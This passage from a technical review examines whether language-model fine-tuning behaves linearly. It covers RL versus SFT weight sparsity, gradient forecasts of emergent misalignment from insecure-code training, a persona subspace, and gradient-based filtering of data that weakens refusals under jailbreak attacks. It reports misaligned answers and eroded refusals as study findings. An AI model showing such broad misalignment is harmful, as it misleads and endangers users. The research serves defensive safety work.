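Refusal training would be a harder test. If it raised the probability of "Sorry" from 1.8% to 98%, a forecast of no change would have a divergence of about 3.8 from the trained model. A linearized model with a divergence of 0.1 or less would capture nearly all of the change.

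The two SFT models are poor proxies for models trained to refuse, because both learned to write long chains of reasoning, which is a much larger change than learning to open some replies with a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SFT operates in a nearly lazy regime, including Malladi and colleagues' work on small classification tasks. Nguyen and colleagues' own results suggest that whether SFT stays in that regime depends on what the model has to learn.

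Because the test is an endpoint linearization, it also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted where training would end.

### Why reinforcement learning may move a model less

Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model writes itself, so it gives rare responses a weaker push than SFT does. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 1.8% of the time. SFT on a refusal that starts with "Sorry" pushes that token's logit by about 0.98. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, the average push is 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.018. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises the average push to about 0.13.

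But this describes only the start of training. With either method, the model has to raise the logit of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by about 8 to refuse 98% of the time, so a model trained in smaller steps may still end up just as far from where it started.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit for reinforcement learning, that each step on the model's own responses can change its output distribution only slightly. They also compared weight matrices before and after training and found that reinforcement learning mostly preserved the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions. It rotated those directions less than SFT did. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' results on activations, although both groups compared public models that differed in data and training settings as well as method.

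### Sparse updates and rounding

Reinforcement learning also leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does, which is another sign that it changes models less. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, against 6% to 15% after SFT. When they repeated two of the runs and trained only the weights that had changed, they got nearly the same models.

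Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to change by roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its rounded value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured how many weights change at each step of GRPO training in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They used five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The training software also stores a more precise copy of the weights, where the small changes accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of the weights in this more precise copy stayed the same after an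 update in a GRPO run on a 30-billion-weight model. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

Reinforcement learning and SFT use the same number formats, so rounding doesn't explain why reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged. Using a test that allows for bfloat16 rounding, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, the sparsity largely disappeared. Sparsity is therefore better evidence that the weight changes were small than that most weights played no part in learning.

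Nguyen and colleagues' table probably contains a mistake. It lists 69.5% unchanged weights for the Klear SFT model, but Zhu and colleagues report 0.6% for that model and 69.5% for the reinforcement learning stage that followed it. The mistake needn't affect the KL divergence, but correcting it would remove an apparent case of SFT that was both sparse and highly nonlinear.

Even truly sparse updates can have nonlinear effects. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, so changes in one layer can still multiply changes in another, as in the two-weight model.

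### Straight paths through training

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 RLVR runs on models with up to 32 billion weights. They fitted straight lines to the value of each weight over the course of training, and to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of responses. They report R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

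| | Typical weight (median R²) | Typical token (median R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 RLVR runs | 0.73–0.87 | 0.73–0.84 |
| One SFT run | 0.43 | 0.34 |

A straight line fitted to a random walk, which has no trend, still gives an R² of about 0.44 on average. The weights in the RLVR runs were clearly more linear than this baseline, but those in the SFT run were not. However, the SFT run used a learning rate of 0.001, which is 100 to 1,000 times higher than in the RLVR runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

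A model's output can also change almost linearly over time even when linearizing it in the weights gives a large error. Suppose both weights in the two-weight model rise steadily from 0.2 to 1.2. The output rises from 0.04 to 1.44, and a straight line fitted to it over time has an R² of 0.97. But the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights predicts a final output of only 0.44.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by examining one layer inside a model. A layer's output changes because its weights change, because its input changes, and because the two changes multiply. This kind of product breaks linearity in the two-weight model, but in the layer they examined it was small compared with the other effects, and most of the change came from the input. However, a single layer can't show how errors accumulate through the whole network.

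One possible explanation for the straight paths under GRPO is noise in the rewards. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, based only on whether the final answer is right. Over many steps, the noise averages out and leaves the most common patterns. In a test of this explanation, reversing the sign of the SFT loss on randomly chosen tokens raised the median R² for weights from 0.43 to 0.58.

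Their theorem assumes that RLVR is lazy rather than proving it. Under that assumption, the gradient keeps roughly the same direction, while its size varies with √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the average reward. This factor rises from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate goes from 20% to 80%. If refusal training raised the success rate from 2% to 98%, the factor would grow from 0.14 to 7. The weights might then move at a very uneven speed, even in the linearized regime.

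The straight path is useful for prediction up to a point. Wang and colleagues drew a line from the starting weights through the weights at step 300 and extended it. Accuracy on competition math problems peaked at the point on the line corresponding to about step 900, then fell. When they alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps, the model needed 180 real steps to match one trained normally for 1,100. Both methods extend a path that training has already begun, so they don't show that the gradient at the starting weights would have been enough.

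### Supervised fine-tuning on short answers

SFT can look much more linear when the task is small. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the weights moved by less than 1% of their original size overall.

Kowsher and Chen also compared a kernel on held-out examples before and after training. The cosine similarity was between 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ and between 0.92 and 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On ARC-Challenge, nearly all the change came in the first of four passes through the data. They conclude that a linear approximation is useful for these tasks but not exact.

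This kernel appears to be the inner product of the model's hidden states at a given layer, not of its gradients, so it can miss changes that would show up in the full NTK. It may also be stable simply because hidden states from different examples are similar. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found that their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. If LLaMA's hidden states share a large common component in the same way, that component would keep the similarity between kernels high even if training changed everything else.

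Still, the contrast with Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning models suggests that the label "SFT" is a poor predictor of linearity. Refusal training resembles BoolQ in that the decision takes only a few tokens, but like reasoning training, it replaces the model's most likely response with a different one.

### RLHF, DPO and refusal training

None of these studies applied endpoint linearization to a model that developers had trained with RLHF, DPO or refusal SFT. The evidence on safety training is therefore indirect, and it differs by method.

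Tomihari uses the empirical NTK to explain why RLHF makes models more confident. He leaves out the higher-order terms because RLHF uses small learning rates, but does not measure how large those terms are. Leaving them out is reasonable for a single step but not necessarily for a whole run.

Tomihari found that the output layer, which converts the last hidden state into logits, finished moving sooner than the other layers. If only the output layer changed, the logits would be exactly linear in its weights. But Tomihari measured each layer's movement as a fraction of that layer's own final distance, so the result doesn't show how much of the change in behaviour came from the output layer.

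The evidence for DPO is a little stronger. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version. These models are general-purpose assistants, so their training is closer to ordinary alignment training than the math models' training is. Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of training examples stayed fairly stable during DPO, although they studied smaller models. Neither result shows that the logits changed linearly. The pre-DPO and post-DPO versions of the Tülu 3 models are public, so researchers could apply Nguyen and colleagues' test to them without new training.

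Extrapolation offers another way to examine preference training. Wang and colleagues describe ExPO, a method by Zheng and colleagues that extends the line from an SFT model through its aligned version:

θ_new = θ_SFT + β · (θ_aligned − θ_SFT), with β > 1

If the logits are linear in the weights, scaling the weight change from alignment by β = 1.5 makes every change in the logits 50% larger. Better benchmark scores after this extrapolation would show that the alignment direction remains useful beyond the trained model, but not that the logits are linear. Suppose alignment raised the logit of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" from −4 to 4. Linear extrapolation with β = 1.5 would raise it to 8. If it rose only to 6, refusals would still increase, and the refusal rate would be only about 0.2 percentage points lower than at 8. Setting β to 0.5 would be a better test, because linearity predicts a logit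 gap of 0 and a refusal rate of 50%, where the rate is most sensitive to changes in the gap.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked an approximate kernel during refusal SFT and found that it stayed fairly stable in relative terms. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training on written refusals rotated the refusal direction. The first result suggests a stable pattern of influence and the second a change in internal representations, but neither study compared the trained model with its linearization.

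Any such comparison should measure the opening of the reply separately, because refusal training seems to have much of its effect there. Guo and colleagues restored most of one model's lost refusals just by starting its replies with an apology. An average over the whole reply can hide errors in the opening. Suppose the linearized model matches the real one exactly over a 200-token reply, except in the first five tokens, where the divergence is 2 per token. The average would be 0.05, as low as for the RLVR models, but the linearized model could still mispredict whether the real one refuses.

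### Learning rate, run length, data and LoRA rank

The optimizer Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. Nguyen and colleagues' longest run had 2,048 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, so a weight could move by about 0.002 if every step went in the same direction. At the learning rate in Wang and colleagues' SFT run, a weight could move that far in two steps. Differences in learning rate may therefore explain much of the apparent difference between training methods.

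Reinforcement learning can't use much higher learning rates. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, training became unstable above about 0.000005. Wang and colleagues found that the weights still followed nearly straight paths at 0.00001, but accuracy on competition problems dropped by roughly 30%. They conclude that small updates aren't the main cause of linearity over time. Update size does matter for linearity in the weights, because the error of a Taylor expansion generally grows with distance from the starting weights. Developers can also limit this distance directly with a penalty, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did.

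Longer runs move models further from the linearized regime. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard math problems for 2,048 steps instead of 512, the linear approximation began to break down. The model gradually lost accuracy on easier problems but solved more of the problems that the starting model had failed to solve. The researchers suggest that learning harder problems requires the model to change its representations. If that is also true of safety training, the linear approximation may describe training on simple refusals better than training on safe behaviour that the starting model can barely produce.

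The number of changed weights also grows with training, but not indefinitely. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a gradual increase under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In another run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of changed weights levelled off at around 20%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 steps. A long run may therefore change few additional weights, though those already changed can keep moving.

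Mukherjee and colleagues think the data matter more than the algorithm. SFT on correct answers the model had written itself left about 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged, no more than ordinary SFT did. The KL penalty made almost no difference in their GRPO experiment, where 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. A developer who wants refusal training to stay close to the starting model might therefore do better to train on refusals the model already writes, perhaps when prompted to be cautious, than to rely on a KL penalty.

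The effect of LoRA rank depends on how the developer scales the adapter. The update is s·BA, where s is a fixed multiplier and B starts at zero. At the start of training, the squared slope of an output is proportional to s² × rank, while the curvature from multiplying B and A is proportional to s. The ratio that Chizat and colleagues use to test for lazy training is therefore proportional to 1/(s × rank). If s stays fixed, doubling the rank halves the ratio and makes the adapter closer to linear. But developers often set s to a constant divided by the rank, in which case the rank has no effect on the ratio.

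This calculation covers only the adapter's nonlinearity, and the rest of the network adds its own. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, so a low rank needn't prevent the model from learning the task. Which directions are trained may matter more than the rank. Zhu and colleagues tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that trains the main directions of each weight matrix, and found no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA. Larger updates along those directions, for example from a higher learning rate, often made training collapse.

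## Whether side effects can be forecast from gradients

Before a training run starts, a developer can compute gradients from the starting weights and the training data. The developer might use these gradients to rank training examples by how much damage they will do, or test prompts by how much the model's answers will change. Predicting the size of a side effect, such as how many more harmless chemistry questions the model will refuse, is harder, and researchers have made much less progress on it.

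Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the most direct test of a first-step forecast. Nadaf studied emergent misalignment, not safety training, and every experiment used LoRA on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### A persona subspace in the starting model

Nadaf began by looking for a feature that bad data might activate. The model wrote plain answers to 12 prompts each in medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf then ran the model over every answer twice, once after an instruction that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as cautious. The answer's text was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the instructions.

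In each domain, the four strongest directions of difference span a "persona subspace". On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the subspaces from two domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of the subspace they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

The model had already been through alignment training, so this can't show which stage of training built the subspace. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in the pretraining of another model, OLMo-3-7B, and still steer the finished assistant. Later training mostly changed how strongly the traits appeared, and DPO caused most of the suppression. If Qwen is similar, alignment training adjusts the strength of a feature that pretraining built.

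### How the first-step forecast works

Nadaf measured broad misalignment on 75 prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Each prompt q came with a misaligned answer and one or more aligned answers of similar length. The margin compares their log-probabilities:

M(q) = log p(misaligned answer | q) − log p(aligned answer | q)

The margin is measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the aligned answer's by about 2.7. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged −79 nats, so the model assigned much higher probability to the aligned answers.

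The forecast combines two gradients at the starting weights: the gradient of the margin, and the gradient of the fine-tuning loss L, averaged over 64 training examples. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its loss gradient, so the step has the direction u = −sign(∇L). The forecast is the inner product

R(q) = ∇M(q) · u

which is the rate at which the margin on q starts to change. In a model with two weights, suppose ∇L is (−2, 5) and ∇M is (3, −1). Then u is (1, −1) and R is 3 + 1 = 4, so a first step of 0.01 should raise the margin by 0.04. This is the one-step rule for Adam, with the margin as the output.

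To test the forecast, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, and separately on the same code presented as material for a security course, with three runs on each dataset. The table compares the forecasts for the 75 prompts with the margin changes that training produced. The slope is the change in margin per unit of R, in millionths.

| Training step | Insecure code: correlation | Slope | Average rise in margin | Educational code: correlation | Slope | Average rise in margin |
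|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 34.5 |
| 180 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 39.5 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 35.0 |
| 375 | 0.79 | 1.60 | 39.5 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 35.0 |

A gradient computed before training therefore accounted for about 60% of the variation between prompts after training. Nadaf takes the flat slope as a sign that the starting model already determines which prompts will be affected, as expected under a linearized view of fine-tuning.

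The flat slope also shows that the margin had almost stopped moving by step 20, when it had completed 95% of its eventual rise. If every step had repeated the first one at a constant learning rate, the slope would have grown almost nineteenfold between steps 20 and 375. Scaling up the first step by the length of the run would therefore have badly mispredicted the size of the change, though a frozen-kernel prediction could reproduce the plateau.

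### What the correlation leaves out

The forecast mostly captures how easily each prompt's margin moves under any fine-tuning. The forecasts for insecure and educational code correlated at 0.99 across prompts, and each predicted the effects of the other dataset almost as well as those of its own. The forecast was higher for insecure code on 69% of prompts, but the average difference was only about 7% of the level the two forecasts shared.

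Answer length may explain part of this. The margin sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so a prompt with long answers tends to have a larger gradient and a margin that can change more. A baseline that used only answer length, or only the size of the margin gradient, would show how much the inner product improves the forecast. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.62 to 0.67, so some of the fit probably comes from a few prompts with very large changes.

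The forecast also distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless datasets. To compare directions in weight space regardless of their lengths, Nadaf averaged the cosine with the margin gradient.

| Direction | Average cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.000003 |
| Weight changes of three published misaligned models | 0.003–0.004 |
| First step on educational code | 0.0179 |
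| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on benign chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| First step on the test's own misaligned answers | 0.0734 |

A developer who screened datasets by this score would have rejected the benign chat before the insecure code. Nadaf doesn't know why ordinary text raises the margin so much, and relies only on comparisons between versions of the same data.

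The model's written answers also did not match the forecast that insecure code would produce more misalignment than educational code. The starting model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples on standard test questions. After training, the rate was 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for educational code. These rates are so low that the comparison is weak evidence either way. The average log-probability margin did rise slightly more with insecure code, as forecast.

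The training used a LoRA adapter, but the forecast seems to describe the first step of full fine-tuning, because its direction covers about 10 billion weights, far more than an adapter contains. The correlation held anyway, which suggests that the pattern across prompts doesn't depend much on which weights change.

Turner and colleagues trained the published misaligned models in the table on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The cosine between these models' weight changes and the margin gradient was five to seven times smaller than for a first step on insecure code. Nadaf concludes that the first-order picture describes the start of training but not the end. But the cosine ignores how far the weights moved, and a long move at a wide angle to the gradient can raise the margin as much as a short move along it. Endpoint linearization would settle the question by measuring how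 much of the rise of about 30 nats in each model's margin is explained by the starting gradient.

Adding an instruction to the training prompts that made the bad behaviour unsurprising lowered the first-step reading by slightly more than the difference in that reading between insecure and educational code. Scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of that effect. Nadaf didn't train the model to the end with the instruction in place, so the forecast that the final model would be less misaligned remains untested.

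### Removing the subspace during training

Nadaf also tested whether the persona subspace causes the misalignment by deleting it during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The activation experiments deleted it from the activations at three layers on every forward pass, while the weight experiments deleted it from the gradients of the matrices that write into those activations. The two sets trained different matrices, so each has its own control. Task adherence is the share of answers to financial questions that were as reckless as the training data.

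| Change during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Task adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None (control for activations) | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace deleted from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace deleted from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| None (control for weight gradients) | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace deleted from weight gradients | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Everything except the persona subspace deleted from weight gradients | 11.5% | 50.7% |

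Deleting the persona subspace from the activations during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, even though Nadaf restored the normal activations before testing. It also prevented the model from learning to give bad financial advice, so the intervention may have blocked a general capacity to play a bad character, or almost any learning from this data. The random subspace is a weak control for these possibilities, because the model's activations lie much less in it than in the persona subspace.

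This result supports the view that training works through existing features, but it is weak evidence for or against linearity. Deleting a feature that financial and general questions share makes their gradients less similar, so a model that was perfectly linear in its weights would also spread the bad advice less.

Deleting the subspace from the weight gradients had no effect, and a linear model could explain that too. The deletion blocked at most 12 of the 5,120 directions in which each matrix can write. Gradient descent could still fit the data with the others, and later layers could turn those changes into activity in the subspace. The last row shows that updates inside the subspace can produce some misalignment, but they evidently weren't necessary. A developer who checked a weight update for overlap with a known persona subspace could therefore miss most of what made the model misaligned.

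Adding increasing amounts of the subspace's leading direction to the original model's activations, without any training, raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 45.4%. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers. The experiment changed activations, not weights, so it also leaves open how the outputs depend on the weights.

### Three failed weight edits

If a known direction in the weights carried the misalignment, a developer could delete it after training. Nadaf tried three edits based on the persona subspace.

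In the original model, Nadaf looked for a direction that represented a misaligned assistant but not the ability to write villains, and deleted it from the matrices. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for writing villains fell by 0.46, so the edit reduced misalignment no more than it reduced a harmless skill. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Nadaf subtracted from each published misaligned model the part of its weight change that lay in the persona subspace, but this didn't selectively reduce misalignment in any of them. That part made up only 0.3% of the weight change, so subtracting it would have little effect even if the model were linear, unless the outputs were unusually sensitive to it. The failure is evidence against using a direction copied from the activations to find the responsible weights, not against linearity.

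Finally, Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from six matrices of the original model and then added the persona direction back to its activations. The smallest tested dose that raised the misalignment margin by more than 4 nats was the same as in the unedited model, and the margin rose about 21% faster as the dose increased. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, 97% of it lay in the deleted subspace. The other matrices were still writing to that part of the activations. The model couldn't have relearned the subspace, because it wasn't trained after the edit.

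All three edits used the same translation from activations to weights, so they are closer to one negative result than to three. Nadaf measured them only with log-probabilities and didn't sample any answers. Deleting the persona subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model worked better, reducing misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%.

Restricting weight changes during training had a small effect. Nadaf found the directions that the three published models' weight changes had in common and prevented a new fine-tuning run from using them. The misalignment margin ended 0.54 nats lower, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but the model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character. This drop in the margin was only borderline significant when Nadaf counted each prompt once. Weight directions taken from finished training runs may be more useful than ones translated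 from activations, but a developer doesn't have them before the first run.

### Bad data from four domains

Nadaf also compared bad data from one domain with the same amount spread over medicine, finance, sports and code. The main measure was the average log-probability of the misaligned answers alone.

| Model | Rise in log-probability of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad data from all four domains | 128.2 nats |
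| Sum of four adapters, each trained on one domain | 115.6 nats |
| Trained on benign data from all four domains | 115.2 nats |

Training on the four domains together had an effect 12.6 nats larger than adding up the separately trained adapters. Nadaf warns developers not to expect that spreading bad data over more topics will dilute it.

The comparison with exact additivity is more informative about linearity. Nadaf's figures imply that one domain alone raised the log-probability by roughly 118 nats. If the four effects added up, the combined adapters would have raised it by more than 400 nats, but three of the four single-domain adapters each raised it by more than the combined adapters did. However, strict linearity applies to logits, and log-probabilities can't rise above zero, so the softmax could account for much of the shortfall.

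The 12.6 nats are weaker evidence. Even in a linear model, training on all the data together can give a different result from adding separate runs, because what the model learns from one domain changes the errors that remain on the others. The result also depends on the measure, since aligned answers also became more likely, and more so after joint training. On the full margin, joint training was 9.2 nats below the summed adapters.

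After training on bad data from four domains, 26.9% of the written answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after benign data from the same number of domains. The average for a single bad domain was 15.4%, which was not reliably different from the rate for four. Training on just code and finance gave 41.0%, so more domains didn't always mean more misalignment.

### Choosing training data by its gradients

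Forecasts have been more useful for choosing data. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for ordinary examples that weaken refusals. They relied on the one-step rule that training on an example lowers the loss on a harmful answer if the two gradients point the same way. Before any fine-tuning, they scored ordinary examples by how similar their gradients were to those of ten harmful requests and answers. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on either the 100 highest-scoring examples or the 100 lowest-scoring ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests whose answers received the highest harmfulness rating.

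| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |
| Most similar to harmful answers | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Least similar to harmful answers | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Highest score after subtracting similarity to safe answers | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest score after subtracting similarity to safe answers | 3.8% | 17.5% |

When examples were ranked only by their similarity to harmful answers, those ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most dangerous. He and colleagues fixed this by subtracting each example's similarity to safe answers to the same requests. This probably helped partly because refusal depends on the gap in likelihood between a harmful answer and a safe one. An example that makes both equally more likely doesn't change that gap.

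With the correction, ranking by the starting gradients selected examples far more damaging than random ones. But the run had only about 25 updates, which favours a first-step forecast. The lowest-ranked Dolly examples were still no safer than random ones. Guo and colleagues later found that choosing data with low gradient similarity left Llama-3.1 complying with more than half of harmful requests.

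Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied the idea to Tülu 3, a training set of 939,343 examples. They ranked the examples using gradients from a separate model with 0.6 billion weights, so the ranking was complete before the main training began. They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to a collection of unsafe responses and trained four models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack got a harmful answer by adding an optimized string of characters to a harmful request.

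| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 20% removed by the new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

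This is the strongest practical result for forecasting from gradients, because it covers a full-sized dataset, compares the method with sensible alternatives and mostly preserves the models' other abilities. It is less clear that the method works for the reason the one-step rule gives. The filter removed 39% of the examples in the WildJailbreak subset, including plain refusals of harmful requests, even though training on such refusals should make a model safer under the one-step rule. The filter may respond partly to the topic of a request, not just to the effect of training on the answer.

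### Tracing misalignment back to its data

Reddy and colleagues also tried to connect insecure code with the harmful answers that models give after being fine-tuned on it. They measured how often a random insecure example had a higher gradient similarity to those answers than a random secure one, where 50% is chance. With gradients from the already misaligned models, the insecure example scored higher 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model. With gradients from the same models before fine-tuning, the figures were 55% and 43%. A developer could have used this method to investigate the Mistral model after fine-tuning, but not to predict its misalignment beforehand.

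Reddy and colleagues conclude that the connection appears only once the model is misaligned, which would suggest that training changed the kernel. But these gradients, like those in Guo and colleagues' Fisher matrix, contain the prediction gaps, which change even in a linear model, whose kernel is fixed. Nadaf detected a difference between insecure and secure code at the starting weights by averaging the gradients of 64 examples, so the signal may be present before fine-tuning but too weak to detect in single examples.

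In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested which examples of bad advice contribute most to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, scored each one using gradients from the fine-tuned model, and retrained on filtered data. The misalignment rate was about 45% with all the data and about the same after removing a random 20%. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a harmful-content classifier rated worst made no significant difference.

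These scores require a finished run, so they can explain its effects only after the fact. Scores from one model were also less useful for another. The rank correlation between different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between repeated runs of the same model. Relying on a small model to forecast which bad examples will matter in a large one is therefore risky, even though a small model worked well for Reddy and colleagues' broader filter.

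### Persona vectors and activations before training

Activations are cheaper to compute than gradients. Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), proposed scoring a training example by how far its answer would push the model along a persona vector, a direction in the activations for a trait such as flattery. For a prompt x, a training answer y and the answer y′ that the starting model would give by itself, the score is

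v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector and a is the activation. If the training answer measures 3 along the vector and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 2. If the model already answers at 3, the score is 0, because there is nothing new to learn.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) shows that Chen and colleagues' score is a rough first-order forecast. The full first-order formula contains a kernel for activations, which is the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the activations on a test prompt and on a training prompt. Replacing this matrix with the identity, and the loss gradient with the difference in activations, gives the score. This saves a lot of computation, but the score no longer depends on the test prompt, so it can't predict which questions will bring a trait out. It can still rank training examples by their effect on the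 trait.

Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for a standard gradient method. Kowal and colleagues tested both by filtering four datasets, each half benign and half bad, and retraining Qwen2.5-7B. The faster score did about as well as the standard method in many cases, though a gradient method aimed at the persona vector did best. Separating good data from bad can be an easy test, since Paulo and colleagues found that an ordinary content classifier could identify the bad examples almost perfectly in a similar half-and-half mixture of career advice.

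Zhang and colleagues come closest to predicting the size of an effect on individual questions. They measured each question's activations along 150 random directions in the starting model, and fitted a regression that predicts how harmless the answers will be after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions left out of the fit, the typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for guessing the average. Because they fitted the regression to scores from the finished model, it couldn't predict the outcome of a run that hadn't happened, though it could save a developer from testing every question after a run.

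They also found a predictor that needs less information from the fine-tuned model. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more the two shifted in the same way during it. At a middle layer, a curve fitted to this overlap accounted for 73% to 84% of the variation between questions, compared with under 5% for random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for less than 30%. One would expect this pattern from the kernel, since similar activations are one of the two things that make gradients similar. The overlap predicts a shift in how the model represents the question, but not whether the answer becomes harmful.

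### From rankings to sizes

A good ranking of training examples doesn't give the size of their effects, because the effects don't add up. A model that Paulo and colleagues trained on a random 5% of their bad advice became slightly more misaligned than one trained on all of it. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, removing 20% of the data reduced the attack success rate from 38.0% to 30.3%, but removing 40% resulted in a rate of 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues use their scores only to rank examples, not to estimate the size of each one's effect.

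Part of the problem is that the model learns less from each example as training goes on, which a frozen-kernel prediction could in principle take into account. The other part is that a large change in log-probabilities can have little effect on behaviour. In Nadaf's experiment, training on insecure code raised the average margin by almost 40 nats, but it started at −79. A typical misaligned answer in the test was still far less likely than the aligned one, which is why the model could give so few misaligned answers.

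Refusal training might be an easier case, because the first few tokens often determine whether a reply is a refusal. A developer could define the margin as the log-probability of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure" on harmless questions that look harmful, and compute its gradient before training. A short trial run could then provide the slope needed to estimate the size of the change in the margin from the forecast. In Nadaf's runs, the slope at step 20 was within 4% of its value at step 375.

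## Whether a trained-in disposition can be removed

A developer who has saved the starting weights can undo any fine-tuning by loading them again. This works for every model, linear or not, so it provides no evidence about the linearized regime. More informative tests are scaling the weight change up or down, subtracting a vector estimated from other training runs, or training the model in the opposite direction.

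In a linear model, scaling or reversing the weight change scales or reverses its effect on the logits. Training in the opposite direction is less exact, because the developer has to choose prompts, and these may not cover every situation in which the disposition appears.

### What counter-training leaves behind

Suppose an exactly linear model has learned to flatter people about their essays, and the developer tries to correct this by training it to be frank about business plans. Output A measures flattery about essays, and output B flattery about business plans. The gradient of A is (1, 0) and the gradient of B is (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8.

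| Stage | Weights | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Train A to 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Train B to 0 | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Train A to 1 again | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.51 |

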